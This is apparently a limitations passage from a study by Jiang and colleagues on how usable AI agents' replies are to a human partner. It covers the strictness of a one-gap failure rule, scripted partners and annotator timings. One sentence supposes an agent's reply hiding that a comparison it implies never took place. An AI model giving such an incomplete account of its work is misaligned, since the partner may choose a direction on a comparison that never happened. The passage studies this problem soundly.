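Failing a reply for a single gap is strict. Among the 300 labelled replies, 29% of those with exactly one gap were still usable to most annotators. If a reply needed two gaps to fail and the other tests stayed the same, the overall failure rate would drop from 54% to between 31% and 43%.

The rule also treats all gaps alike. An unexplained "R09" in an aside may do the partner no harm and calls for a short question at most. But an unexplained setting may hide the fact that the agent had no large model to compare with, which could lead her to choose a direction based on a comparison that never took place.

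Jiang and colleagues could not measure such consequences, because the partner's messages were scripted. She never asked what R07 meant, and she sent her next request regardless of what the agent had written. A real partner could ask, and the answer would become common ground for later replies. She might also guess the meaning wrong, or give up on the reply and redo the work herself.

Annotators spent longer on the replies that the majority failed, a median of 85 seconds compared with 50 for the others. Reading time doesn't measure what they would have done next, and the failed replies may have differed in other ways, such as having harder subjects.

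The results also come from only four projects, with failure rates ranging from 41% for a subscription price change to 66% for finding mislabelled data. The reader model represents an expert in the field, so a partner from outside it would probably find more of the terms unfamiliar. A more direct test would give real partners either the original reply or the rewrite, and record which decision they made, how many questions they asked and how long the job took.
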